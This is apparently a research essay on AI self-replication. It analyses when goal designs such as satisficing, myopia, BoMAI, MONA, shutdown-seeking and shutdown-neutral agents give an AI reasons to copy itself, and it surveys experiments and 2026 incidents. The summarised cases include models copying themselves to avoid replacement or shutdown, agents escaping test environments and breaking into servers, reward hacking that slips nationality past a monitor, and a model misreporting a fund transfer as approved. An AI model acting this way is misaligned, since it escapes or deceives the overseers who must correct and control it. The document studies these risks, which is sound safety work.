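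Suppose the AI in the backup example could release a program that spreads from server to server, finishes the job with probability 0.95, and never stops spreading. For a satisficer with a threshold of 0.8, this is as acceptable as making one copy. A maximiser whose only goal is to finish the job would choose it over three instances, which succeed with probability 0.936. The job is finite, but neither AI's goal covers what the program does afterwards. Designing the AI to stop once it has succeeded wouldn't help, because the program would still be running.

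The exact wording of a limited target can matter. An AI whose goal is to make *at least* 32 paperclips still succeeds if its proxy goes on to make a billion. With a goal of *exactly* 32, it fails as soon as the proxy makes one more, so it has a strong reason to build a proxy that stops making paperclips at 32. It might still release a proxy that spreads forever without making any more. An impact penalty would discourage this only if it covered everything the proxy did, including after the job was finished.

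Quantilizers have some protection against this problem. MIRI accepts that building a maximiser can be a very good way to satisfice, but points out that it isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If ordinary plans almost never hand the decision to a maximiser, a quantilizer will rarely do so, even if that would work very well. But if the ordinary plans come from people who hand most of their work to AI agents, the quantilizer may delegate too.

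## Myopic, time-limited and shutdown-seeking goals

Limiting how far ahead an AI looks may prevent copying better than limiting how much it tries to achieve, which does not stop it from using copies. A copy usually takes work to set up and becomes useful only later. The AI has to find a machine, move its files there and bring the copy up to date.

Suppose that making a copy costs an AI 10 units of utility now, and that the copy returns 1 unit at every step from step 5 onwards. If the AI applies a discount factor γ to each step of delay, as Orseau's copy-centred agent does, it values the copy's returns at

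γ⁵ + γ⁶ + γ⁷ + … = γ⁵ / (1 − γ)

This comes to about 95 if γ is 0.99, so the AI makes the copy, but only about 5.9 if γ is 0.9, so it does not. The two options are equally good when γ is about 0.93. How fast a result loses value also depends on the length of a step. With a γ of 0.99, a result loses half its value after about 69 steps, which is more than two months if a step is a day and about a minute if it is a second.

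An AI might instead give full weight to everything within a fixed number of steps and ignore the rest. If it counts *H* steps, including the present one, it gets *H* − 5 units from the copy. It makes the copy only if *H* − 5 is more than 10, so it has to count at least 16 steps. *The Shutdown Problem* describes a similar effect, in which more patient agents will give up more to control whether anyone presses their shutdown button.

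A *myopic* agent gives little or no weight to results beyond a short horizon. It will still copy itself if copying is rewarded immediately. For example, if an operator rewards an AI as soon as it starts each new instance, even an AI with a γ of 0 will start as many as it can.

Myopia can also remove a reason not to copy, because the risk of discovery deters an AI only if it cares about the time when discovery is likely. Suppose an unauthorised copy gains an AI 1 unit immediately, but people will discover the copy at step 30 and respond in a way that loses the AI 10 units. An AI with a γ of 0.99 values that loss at 7.4 units and does not make the copy, while an AI with a γ of 0.9 values it at only 0.42 units and does.

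### Discounting and expansion

An AI that discounts the future won't necessarily stop expanding. Bostrom considers an AI that discounts at an exponential rate, while the speed of light keeps its resources from growing exponentially. The resources it could gain in the very distant future are worth almost nothing to it today, but he points out that the same is true of whatever it would give up to get them. If the AI will send out another space probe in 100 million years, discounting shrinks the value of what it gives up for the probe about as much as the value of what it gains.

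The discount factor γ determines whether copying is worthwhile, but it does not make an AI stop copying after a certain time. An AI that makes a copy at step *t* loses 10γᵗ of reward, discounted to the present, and gains γᵗ⁺⁵ / (1 − γ). Both amounts contain γᵗ, so the gain is always the same multiple of the loss. An AI with a γ of 0.99 will make a copy at step 1,000 for the same reason that it makes one now, and an AI with a γ of 0.9 will not make one at either time.

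Expansion can still end because copies become less useful. When the best servers are used up and each new copy returns only 0.1 per step, an AI with a γ of 0.99 values a new copy's returns at 9.5 and stops copying. An AI with a γ of 0.999 values them at more than 99 and keeps copying. The more patient AI will expand further, which may also help it outgrow its rivals.

### Deadlines

An AI with a fixed deadline eventually stops copying itself. Suppose it gives full weight to the first 100 steps, numbered 0 to 99, and none to anything later. A copy made at step *t* returns 95 − *t* before the deadline, so the last copy worth making is at step 84. An AI that always looks 100 steps ahead has no last step for copying, because its horizon moves forward with it.

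The AI does not care whether its copies keep running after the deadline, so it will not delete them beforehand if doing so would take any effort.

The copies' later behavior depends on how the designers worded the goal. If the goal names a calendar date, exact copies have the same deadline as the original. If the goal covers "the 100 steps after I start", each copy has its own deadline. A copy that starts at step 84 has a goal that covers events until step 183, and making further copies is worthwhile for it until step 168. Copying could therefore continue forever, even though each copy's goal covers only the 100 steps after its own start.

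### An AI that cares about one episode

An AI has no use for a copy that can help only after everything the AI cares about is over. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent designed on this principle, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and gives it a reward between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and BoMAI gets no reward for the remaining steps. It chooses its actions to maximize its reward in the current episode.

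BoMAI cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, and by then it has received all the reward it was trying to get. A copy on an outside server would come too late to help, however capable BoMAI became. Cohen and colleagues proved that it eventually gets at least as much reward as a human mentor would. The mentor chooses BoMAI's actions in some episodes, less and less often as it learns.

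BoMAI has to learn how the world works, and it might learn something false. It could believe that its reward is whatever number the operator gives it, or that its reward is whatever number is in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both theories fit everything BoMAI has seen. But if it believed the second, it might try to trick the operator into starting something outside the room that would eventually change the number in memory.

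Cohen and colleagues therefore make BoMAI favor theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. For each extra memory cell a theory needs, they multiply its initial weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, a theory that needs five extra cells starts with a hundred-thousandth of the weight it would otherwise have. A theory that keeps track of the outside world during the episode should need more memory than one that treats it as frozen until the door opens.

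They call a theory *benign* if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in the same episode caused. Their main safety theorem is

lim (β → 0) P(from some episode on, BoMAI's leading theory is always benign) = 1

Cohen and colleagues can make it as likely as they want that BoMAI eventually has no incentive to influence the outside world, by making the penalty for memory severe enough. Their proof first shows that BoMAI's leading theory eventually becomes almost perfectly accurate. It then shows that if β is small enough, this theory probably ends up needing no more memory than a perfectly accurate one. Finally, they assume that every sufficiently accurate theory that isn't benign needs more memory than that, so the leading theory must be benign.

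The assumption about memory is plausible but unproven. Cohen and colleagues found some support for it: among AI programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard, those that dealt with larger environments used more memory. The theorem also requires that BoMAI considers the truth among its theories, that no information leaks out of the room and that nobody tampers with the computer. To be sure of including the truth, BoMAI has to consider so many theories that nobody could run it. The guarantee also doesn't limit how long the AI takes to become safe, though Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early on that it gets no more reward once the door opens.

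BoMAI is indifferent to copies of itself outside the room, rather than opposed to them. If the operator asks for a plan to run a hospital's paperwork and gives the highest reward to a plan that involves a thousand permanent copies of BoMAI, BoMAI has a reason to propose that plan. It would gain nothing by adding instructions for switching the copies off, unless the operator rewarded those too. It might also use copies on spare computers inside the room if they helped it answer faster.

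### Myopic training with far-sighted approval

Most useful AI agents have to act outside a sealed room, and their actions have lasting effects. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed a training method for such agents called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (*MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want.

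In ordinary reinforcement learning, training makes an action more likely if high rewards follow it, even many steps later. MONA instead trains each action on two things that are available straight away:

score = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be. In the earlier copying example with a γ of 0.99, ordinary training would teach the agent to copy itself, because it would lose 10 and eventually gain about 95. With MONA, the score for copying is −10 plus the approval, so the agent learns to copy itself only if the approval is more than 10. An overseer who expects a useful extra worker might give 95, and one who expects to lose control of the copy might give −50.

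Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three experiments, none of which involved a model copying itself. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its programs passed these tests and earned high rewards, but did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote better programs.

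In the loan experiment, the model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more favorably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. The MONA model did not do this, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

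The third experiment used a simple grid world in which the agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. The game ended when a camera detected a block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead obstructed the camera's view with one block so that they could score with both. The MONA agent pushed in a single block, as intended.

These results depend on the overseer judging an action before seeing its outcome. In a variation on the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a fixed version of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The agent then learned to pass the nationality on to that model, and the hack returned. Similarly, an overseer who approved of copying whenever output rose afterwards would restore the incentive that MONA is supposed to remove.

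MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. If one step is long enough for an agent to start a copy and benefit from it, MONA will not discourage copying. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend steps no longer than the overseer can accurately evaluate. This may make the agent less capable, because it will not learn good strategies whose value the overseer does not recognise.

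Training an agent myopically does not guarantee that it has a myopic goal. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model could still pursue longer-term hacks because of a character its developers had given it in some other way. MONA removes one source of long-term plans for an agent to copy itself, but leaves any existing copies running unless the overseer approves of shutting them down. Farquhar and colleagues mention self-replication as a reason developers might need such methods, because once AI agents are spread too widely, developers may be unable to correct bad behavior even if they notice it.

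### Wanting to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down. To get useful work out of it, its designers would put obstacles between it and shutdown. For example, they might lock the shutdown button in a safe and offer to open the safe once the AI had completed enough tasks. If the AI learned to hack the lock, it would use this dangerous new ability to shut itself down. In his argument for self-preservation, Omohundro also makes an exception for an agent that wants to be turned off.

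Goldstein and Robinson argue that the goal of shutting down largely avoids the endless checking that Bostrom expects from an AI whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. While the AI is still thinking, it can be sure that it hasn't yet succeeded, and once it has shut down, it can't check anything.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) summarises a 2016 model by Martin and colleagues of a very simple shutdown-seeking agent. The agent receives a negative reward in every state except a permanent "death" state, where its reward is zero, so it tries to die as soon as possible. This makes it fairly safe but not very useful. If it counts only its own rewards, it has no reason to care whether a copy is running elsewhere. If it adds up the rewards of all its copies, each running copy lowers the total, so it has a reason to make none and to shut down any that exist.

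The designers therefore have to specify what counts as the AI shutting down. If only the present instance has to stop, the AI might start a copy to help it open the safe and then leave the copy running. An exact copy would at least have the goal of shutting down too, but a proxy agent might not. For example, a program the AI wrote to break into the safe could go on breaking into other systems after the AI was off, and the AI would have had no reason to prevent this.

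Including every copy in the goal creates a different danger. Goldstein and Robinson warn that an AI that considered itself identical to all its copies, or to all similar systems, might try to destroy the world. They also warn that training could accidentally produce an AI that wants to shut down as many times as possible. If that AI counted its copies' shutdowns as its own, it would have a reason to make copies just so they could shut down.

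How long the AI wants to stay off also matters. Goldstein and Robinson note that an AI that wants only a temporary shutdown might set up defences to stop people from permanently disabling it while it is off. A copy or proxy left on guard could be one of those defences. An AI that wants to stay off permanently would not need to protect its ability to turn back on, but it might see its stored backups as a threat because someone could use them to restart it.

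### Not caring how long life lasts

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes an AI that neither seeks nor avoids shutdown. It has preferences between lives of the same length, but none between lives of different lengths. For example, it prefers making five paperclips before a shutdown at noon to making only four. But it has no preference between either of these and running until midnight, however many paperclips it would make by then.

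An AI that has no preference between running for a shorter or longer time will not give anything up to change the chances of either. Thornley calls this *neutrality* and derives it from the AI's preferences together with some conditions that competent agents should meet. Thornley compares it to winning a free ice cream whose flavor is chosen by spinning a wheel. If you don't prefer any flavor to another, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

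In his main example, a paperclip-making AI can resist shutdown by giving up one paperclip:

| | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because resisting gets it more paperclips on average. Thornley's AI compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gets it one more paperclip for both lengths, so it allows shutdown.

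Some options are better for a long life and worse for a short one. Thornley's fuller rule adds up an option's expected utility for each possible length of life, ignoring how the option changes the probabilities of those lengths. Suppose the AI in the earlier copying example doesn't discount the future and could run for 10 or 100 steps. Making a copy would lose it 10 units of utility and gain it 5 in the short life or 95 in the long one. The net results are −5 and 85, which add up to 80, so the AI makes the copy. This rule lets the AI act for long-term gains without giving it any interest in extending its own life.

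This removes only one reason for copying. Thornley's AI won't use resources to make a copy that only helps it avoid shutdown, but it may still make copies as extra workers or as protection against accidents, which Thornley treats differently from shutdown. His example is a rubbish-collecting robot that waits for a gap in the traffic because a car could wreck it even if no one sends a shutdown signal. For the same reason, the archive AI could make a copy on another server in case its own server failed. That copy might then survive an order to shut down the first server, even though the AI never meant it to. Thornley discusses a similar accident, in which an AI happens to build its factory on top of the only shutdown button, and recommends having several ways to shut an AI down.

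Neutrality can even make copying more likely. In another of Thornley's examples, an AI can earn $1 honestly and then probably earn another $100, or it can steal $2 and probably be shut down before earning any more. Honest work brings in about $100 on average and theft about $3. The AI steals anyway, because theft brings in an extra dollar however long it runs. In the earlier archive example, a 25% chance of discovery was enough to deter the AI from making an unauthorised copy. If discovery would only lead the operators to shut it down, a neutral archive AI would likewise ignore that risk and copy itself to raise its chance of finishing from 0.8 to 0.96.

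Thornley replies that people could shut a reckless AI down and retrain it to dislike whatever it had done. This is reasonable for a single instance, but if the AI has made unauthorised copies, people would have to find them all. Neutrality also applies only to the AI's own shutdown. If a copy writes 90 catalogue entries a day, the original may have a reason to stop people from switching that copy off. Designers could try to prevent this by defining shutdown as a signal sent to every instance at once.

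Some evidence suggests that training can produce neutrality. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* describes a method that trains agents to choose at random between the best lives of each length. In environments that differed from those in training, these agents were significantly less likely than others to make sacrifices to influence when they would shut down. However, an AI that won't make sacrifices to delay its own shutdown could still build another agent.

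Thornley accepts that new agents might resist shutdown on the AI's behalf. He replies that exact copies would also be neutral about shutdown, and that it would be hard to make a capable agent that isn't. The AI would probably have to train such an agent. It would then face its own alignment problem, as Salib argues, and people could watch for the training. But an AI doesn't need to train a new agent if it can install an existing model, as Claude and GPT models did with Qwen in the replication experiments described earlier, and that model might not be neutral about shutdown.

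In one kind of case, Thornley's AI has a positive reason to build an agent that resists shutdown. Suppose a money-making AI is about to learn which of two situations it is in. In the first, it will certainly have a long life but earn nothing more. In the second, people will probably shut it down early, but it will earn another $3 if they don't. Before it finds out, the AI can build a robot that will resist shutdown in the second situation. A short life is worth $2 with or without the robot, but the robot makes a larger share of the possible long lives profitable, raising their average value from $2.50 to about $3.33. The AI therefore builds the robot, even though it would not resist shutdown itself once it knew its situation.

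Thornley thinks this will rarely matter in practice, because the AI has to make the commitment in advance and pay for it. In this example, if a dollar counts equally in short and long lives, the AI will build the robot only if it costs less than about 42 cents. That limit might rule out most robots, but starting a program on a spare server could cost much less.

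## What present AI systems do when copying would help them

Language models can copy themselves when told to, but there is much less evidence about whether they choose to do so unasked. A model that copies itself unasked might do so because the copy would help with its task. It might be taking an instruction too far, as when an agent told to keep a service running starts dozens of copies to be safe. It might be playing a role it learned from text, such as a competent engineer or a fictional AI that escapes its makers. Or it might value copies for their own sake.

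In its tests of AI agents, Anthropic (2026) distinguishes *harmful compliance*, in which a model carries out a harmful request, from *agentic misalignment*, in which it acts on motives of its own. Most experiments on copying do not separate the two.

### Copying on request

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) told two models to replicate themselves and gave each ten attempts. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded five times and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B succeeded nine times. Neither model refused. In a further test, the AI copied itself just before it shut down, but only because the researchers had added code instructing it to do so.

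The same group at Fudan University in Shanghai then tested 32 systems, with ten runs each. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of them copied themselves at least once. The researchers had asked for the copies, and "no human intervention" in the title means that the systems carried out the task without human help.

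Newer models are much more capable than these. On RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 test of the separate skills that replication requires, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. In the experiments in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Claude Opus 4.6 set up a working model on another machine in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, did so in 6%. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models stronger than GLM-5.2 also completed the whole process in Anthropic's October 2026 test, described earlier.

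Refusal rates are better evidence of what models choose to do than success rates are. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and Qwen3.5-122B in 77 of 124, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused in only 4 of 40. But the task also required breaking into a computer, so a model might have refused because it objected to the hacking rather than the copying. Models that agreed may just have been following instructions.

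### Copying without a request

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, gave agents a job in which copying themselves would help, without mentioning copying to them. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster of computers and had to keep its request queue and response time at healthy levels. When requests surged, it could start more instances of itself. The researchers tested 18 models, three of them both with and without a reasoning mode, for a total of 21 configurations. Each configuration had ten runs, and the agent copied itself at least once in 157 of the 210.

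An instrumental reason easily explains this. Engineers routinely start more instances of a service to handle a surge, and an operator might well have wanted the agent to do the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted how often the agents ended up with more than the three instances they needed. Qwen 2.5 72B exceeded three in every run and made 66 copies in total. Claude Sonnet 4 made exactly two copies in every run, which brought it to three instances. Both models could copy themselves every time, so ability does not explain the difference. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the experiment.

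Making too many copies is still weak evidence of wanting them. Nothing in the instructions indicated that three instances were enough or that extra ones had any downside, so an agent that cared only about the service might have made too many because it did not know how many it needed. The reasoning of one Qwen3 8B agent fits this explanation. When the service was still overloaded after its first copy, the agent checked whether that copy was working before making another. With reasoning on, Qwen3 8B made too many copies in five of ten runs, compared with seven of ten without it.

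The researchers then told four of the models that they were "not permitted to consume or interfere with any cluster resources". In a third version, they added that a failed agent would be shut down and replaced. The table shows how many of ten runs included at least one copy.

| Model | Original task | With the ban on using resources | With the ban and the shutdown threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 0 | 0 |
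| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| o4-mini | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B without reasoning | 10 | 9 | 9 |

Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models complied perfectly with the ban, but their results show this only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Sonnet 4 kept making two copies per run. It may have ignored the rule or understood it differently. The rule was hard to take literally because the agent was already using the cluster's resources just by running.

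They also interpret the results for o4-mini, an OpenAI model, as a sign that a threat to a model's survival can make it disregard a restriction. Under threat, o4-mini made ten copies in total instead of two, but the number of runs with any copying rose only from two to three, which could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a real rise from 20% to 30% would take nearly 300 runs of each version.

In the second main experiment, an automated process kept shutting down instances of the agent's service. The agents made copies in 131 of 210 runs. In 25 runs, they also set up a separate service that the process was not cutting back, which the researchers counted as an escape. Claude Sonnet 4 made an average of 6.3 copies per run, up from two. The researchers describe this as a response to survival pressure.

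But each agent's "primary mission", according to its instructions, was to keep its service continuously available, so it would have had a reason to make copies even if it had no interest in its own survival. An experimenter could separate the two motives by having a different program keep the service available after the agent shut down. An agent that cared only about its mission would then have no reason to copy itself, but one that wanted to survive might still do so.

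Agents based on open models copied the model's weights, while those based on closed models such as Claude copied only the surrounding software, which kept using the same model on the developer's computers.

Pan and colleagues describe one case in which Qwen 2.5 72B copied itself without an explicit instruction to do so. The user had asked the model to keep the system running during an upgrade, and the model read a notice that a new version would replace it. It concluded that shutting down would interrupt its work, and copied itself to another server. The notice gave the risk of self-replication as the reason for the upgrade, which may have suggested the idea. The model most likely interpreted the user's instruction too broadly. The researchers do not say how often this happened.

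Two other experiments have similar problems. In 2024, Meinke and colleagues found that models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning they would be replaced. Zhang and colleagues also cite InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark by He and colleagues, as evidence that models trained with reinforcement learning may adopt self-replication as an intermediate goal. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) classifies the Meinke experiment as a test of capability with strong nudging, and InstrumentalEval as a mixture of capability and propensity (what a model tends to choose).

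### Forbidden tools and simulated worlds

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models will use a dangerous tool that the rules clearly forbid. It has 979 scenarios, 26 of which involve an AI copying itself, and runs each one under six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline or a threat to the model's survival. The model has a safe tool and a forbidden one, and the instructions say that both will do the job. But the safe tool always returns an error, so the model can finish only by breaking the rules. The tools are simulated, so no copying takes place.

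Across all the scenarios, which also cover hacking and biological and chemical weapons, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79% for choosing the forbidden tool under pressure. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8%, but this rose to 59.3% when the forbidden tools had harmless names. The warnings about what the tools did were the same in both cases, so the model seems to have reacted more to alarming names than to the consequences.

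These scores show how readily a model will use a forbidden means when the permitted one fails, but they are little evidence of whether it values copies. The sterile-tool test described earlier gives the AI an option better than a copy, whereas in these scenarios the alternative to copying never works. A model with no interest in copies could therefore copy itself in every scenario just to finish its task.

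Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents in a simulated grid world and described the environment and the available actions, but gave them no goal. Agents used up energy, collected more from the grid, and died if they ran out. An agent could reproduce by spending 150 units of energy. In a test with GPT-4o-mini and plentiful energy, the population grew exponentially over 200 steps, and most agents reproduced almost as soon as they had enough energy.

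The agents had not been given a goal that creating more agents would serve, so they seem more likely to have reproduced because they were playing a learned role than because it was useful to them. Text about things that eat, reproduce and die is mostly about living things, and a model that continues the pattern will reproduce too. "Reproduce" was also on a short list of actions, so even an agent that chose at random would sometimes have done it. The offspring were new characters in the simulation, and no model copied its weights.

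Another of their experiments shows how much the description of a situation can matter. Two agents were very low on energy, and each could get more only by killing the other and taking what it had. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials with the ordinary instructions and in 17% when the instructions called the situation a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials either way, and the two Claude models never attacked. GPT-4o's change in behavior is hard to explain if it had a stable desire to survive, unless it took "game" to mean that nothing was at stake.

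### Incidents in 2026

AI agents have broken out of test environments in 2026, but accounts of these incidents do not describe them copying themselves. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that when Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from one, it did not transfer its weights or replicate. In May and June, experimental OpenAI agents left each other about 18,000 posts on a public website, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI admits to 'wiki incident'* (2026). Agents later broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the agents were aggressively pursuing the cybersecurity challenges it had assigned and treating restrictions as obstacles, and had not developed objectives of their own.

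Qazinform's *OpenAI calls AI agents' Hugging Face breach a 'warning shot'* reports that OpenAI also found agents had adopted goals from one another. A goal can spread this way without any AI copying itself. An agent that wanted other systems to share its goal might find it easier to persuade agents that were already running than to make copies of itself.

The closest thing to a real case of unrequested copying is a misconfigured agent that kept starting new instances on a user's cluster. Zhang and colleagues mention it in passing and do not say which model it was or what task it had. The misconfiguration could explain the behavior without any desire for copies.

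### Why training can leave different motives

The *behavioral selection model*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains why an AI's behavior in training is a poor guide to its motives. When training rewards a behavior, the patterns of thought that produced it gain influence over what the AI does later. Because training responds to the behavior, it does not favor one motive over another if both lead to the same actions.

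Suppose developers train an agent to look after online services, and starting a copy of itself is always the best response to a surge in traffic. The agent might make copies because it wants the service to recover, because it wants the reward, because it is imitating engineers it has read about, or because it likes having copies. All four motives earn the same reward, so which ones the agent ends up with depends on which were strongest or easiest to learn at the start. A language model's training text probably contains many more engineers dealing with surges than AIs that value copies for their own sake, so imitating engineers is probably stronger or easier to learn at the start than valuing copies.

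Training can tell the motives apart if it includes situations in which they lead to different actions. Suppose some tasks penalise unnecessary copies, so that an agent that likes copies earns 5% less reward than one that wants the service to recover. As a simple illustration, suppose also that each round of training multiplies a motive's influence by the reward it earns. After *n* rounds,

relative influence of liking copies = starting influence × 0.95ⁿ

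After 100 rounds, this is about 0.6% of its starting value. If no task penalised unnecessary copies, it would never fall.

A terminal replicator that understood its training could avoid this by making only useful copies until training ended. Redwood's model allows for such an AI, because a motive can also gain influence by leading the AI to behave well in training to gain power later. Adding more tasks that penalise unnecessary copies would not remove this motive, since the AI would pass those too. This selection among motives during training is different from selection among copies that compete for computers.

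### Telling the motives apart

An experiment by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues shows how to investigate motives by changing one feature of a situation at a time, though it did not study copying. They gave ten models seven computing tasks, such as saving a training run before a cost-control system ended it. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which was usually against the rules. Every model attempted eight versions of each task, with three attempts per version. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

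When the rules allowed the shortcut and it was useful, the models took it in 17 of 210 runs. When the rules allowed it but it did not help with the task, they took it in only one. When the rules forbade it, they took it in 4 of 210 runs if the official procedure worked and in 37 if it did not. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. This is good evidence that they took the shortcut mostly because it was useful, rather than for its own sake.

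The models' accounts of their actions were less reliable. In one run, Gemini 3 Flash described a transfer of funds as approved by the finance department when it had not been. A model's explanation of why it copied itself could be just as misleading, so an experiment should look mainly at what the model does when circumstances change.

The same approach could work for copying. The four explanations make different predictions:

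| Reason for copying | A copy would not help | A better tool is available | The rules clearly forbid copying | The task is presented as a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It helps with the task | Makes no copy | Uses the tool | Copies only if the task matters more than the rule | Little change |
| It takes an instruction too far | Makes no copy, unless the wording seems to ask for one | Uses the tool | Stops copying | Little change |
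| It is playing a learned role | Depends on the role | Depends on the role | Depends on the role | May behave very differently |
| It values copies for their own sake | Makes copies if they cost little | May still prefer a copy | Copies only if copies matter more than the rule | Little change |

Researchers could build on Zhang and colleagues' first experiment by adding the sterile-tool test. They would tell the agent that three instances are enough and offer it a simple program that handles requests better than a copy would. If the agent still started copies, no matter how they worded the task, a terminal preference for copying itself would be more plausible.

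However, the ordinary models in Hao and Ho's survey rarely approved a copy that would do no useful work. The newest models in Zhang and colleagues' study date from around May 2025, so its results may not apply to current models.

The test would be less reliable if models recognised it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found 11 runs in which a model clearly wrote that it might be in a test, and it avoided the shortcut in ten of them. They could not tell how many other models suspected the same without writing it down.

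## The argument that selection ends in goals that value replication

Even if no AI values copies for their own sake today, selection might fill later populations with AIs that do. The argument has four premises:

1. AIs differ in their goals.
2. Copies inherit the goals of the AIs they come from.
3. Some goals lead AIs to leave more copies than others.
4. This continues for many generations, and nothing stops it or changes which goals lead to the most copies.

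If all four are true, the goals that lead to the most copies will become the most common. The usual conclusion is that later AIs will be terminal replicators, whatever the first ones valued. This stronger claim needs further argument, because an AI can become common without valuing copies of itself, as a popular model does when people download it.

### Why evolved agents might value descendants

The economist Hanson (2021) makes the boldest version of the argument in *On Evolved Values*. He predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants, whether biological or artificial, will "directly and abstractly" know that they value having more descendants.

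Hanson starts from the claim that selection favors creatures that act as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted as many long-run descendants as possible. People do this through a jumble of habits and desires they poorly understand. He expects a simple, explicit aim to work better when environments vary, because an agent can use it to work out what to do.

Suppose one AI has a habit of copying itself onto any idle server, while another wants as many copies of itself as possible. They behave the same way until the operators start checking idle servers and deleting the copies they find. The first AI keeps copying itself onto idle servers, while the second looks for somewhere safer to put its copies.

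Hanson thinks strict rules about reproduction would not change the outcome. If a world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favor agents that won its approval, and he expects them to want that approval as a means to having descendants. This doesn't seem to follow, because the government could give permission to agents that cared about public service, and those agents could multiply without caring how many of them there were. In a note added to the post, Hanson allows that there may be many equilibria, including some in which maximizing reproduction also serves other values, though he doubts such an equilibrium would last.

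In *Evolved Preferences* (1997), he had already asked whether evolution would change our descendants' values, and had recommended a model from *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990) by the economists Hansson and Stuart. In their model, the population grows to the largest size the environment can support. In equilibrium, every agent has the preferences with the highest biological fitness, given the available resources. These agents act as if they were maximising the well-being per person of present and future generations, with no discount for the future, rather than having as many children as they can straight away. According to Collins, in *Natural selection and saving*, Hansson and Stuart suggest that harsh environments select for a stronger preference for saving. By the same logic, an AI that saves its earnings to buy servers might eventually have more copies than one that spends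 everything on renting servers.

The model supports a weaker claim than Hanson's. Preferences about work, saving and consumption can have the highest fitness without being preferences *for* fitness.

Bostrom gives a bleaker account in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He contrasts agents that pursue only fitness with agents that spend some of their resources on things people value, such as play, art and friendship. If those things don't help an agent compete, the fitness-maximisers could gradually displace everyone else. He considers this a serious possibility but doesn't predict it.

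Hendrycks applied similar reasoning to AI in 2023. As Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?*, he argued that AI development will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success), and that natural selection usually produces selfish creatures that seek dominance. But a selfish AI need not be a terminal replicator. For example, it might refuse to share its computing power because it wants all of it for making paperclips.

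### How quickly a goal can spread

The geneticist George Price found an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Let *w* be the number of copies an AI leaves in the next generation, and let *z* measure the trait, such as how much the AI values copies. If w̄ is the average of *w*, and z′ is the average trait among an AI's own copies, then

Δz̄ = Cov(w / w̄, z) + E[(w / w̄) × (z′ − z)]

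The covariance, Cov, is positive when AIs with more of the trait leave more copies than average. The expression after the plus sign is the average difference in the trait between copies and their originals, with more weight on originals that leave more copies. It is zero when copies inherit the trait exactly.

The equation uses relative numbers of copies. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, points out that a gene that saves a whole species does not become more common within that species, because it helps every member equally. Similarly, an AI that persuades a government to build data centres for all AIs does not increase its own share of the population.

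Suppose 1% of AIs are terminal replicators, their copies always inherit that goal, and they leave 2% more copies per generation than other AIs do. If *z* is 1 for a replicator and 0 for any other AI, the average of *z* is the replicators' share of the population. In the first generation, it changes by

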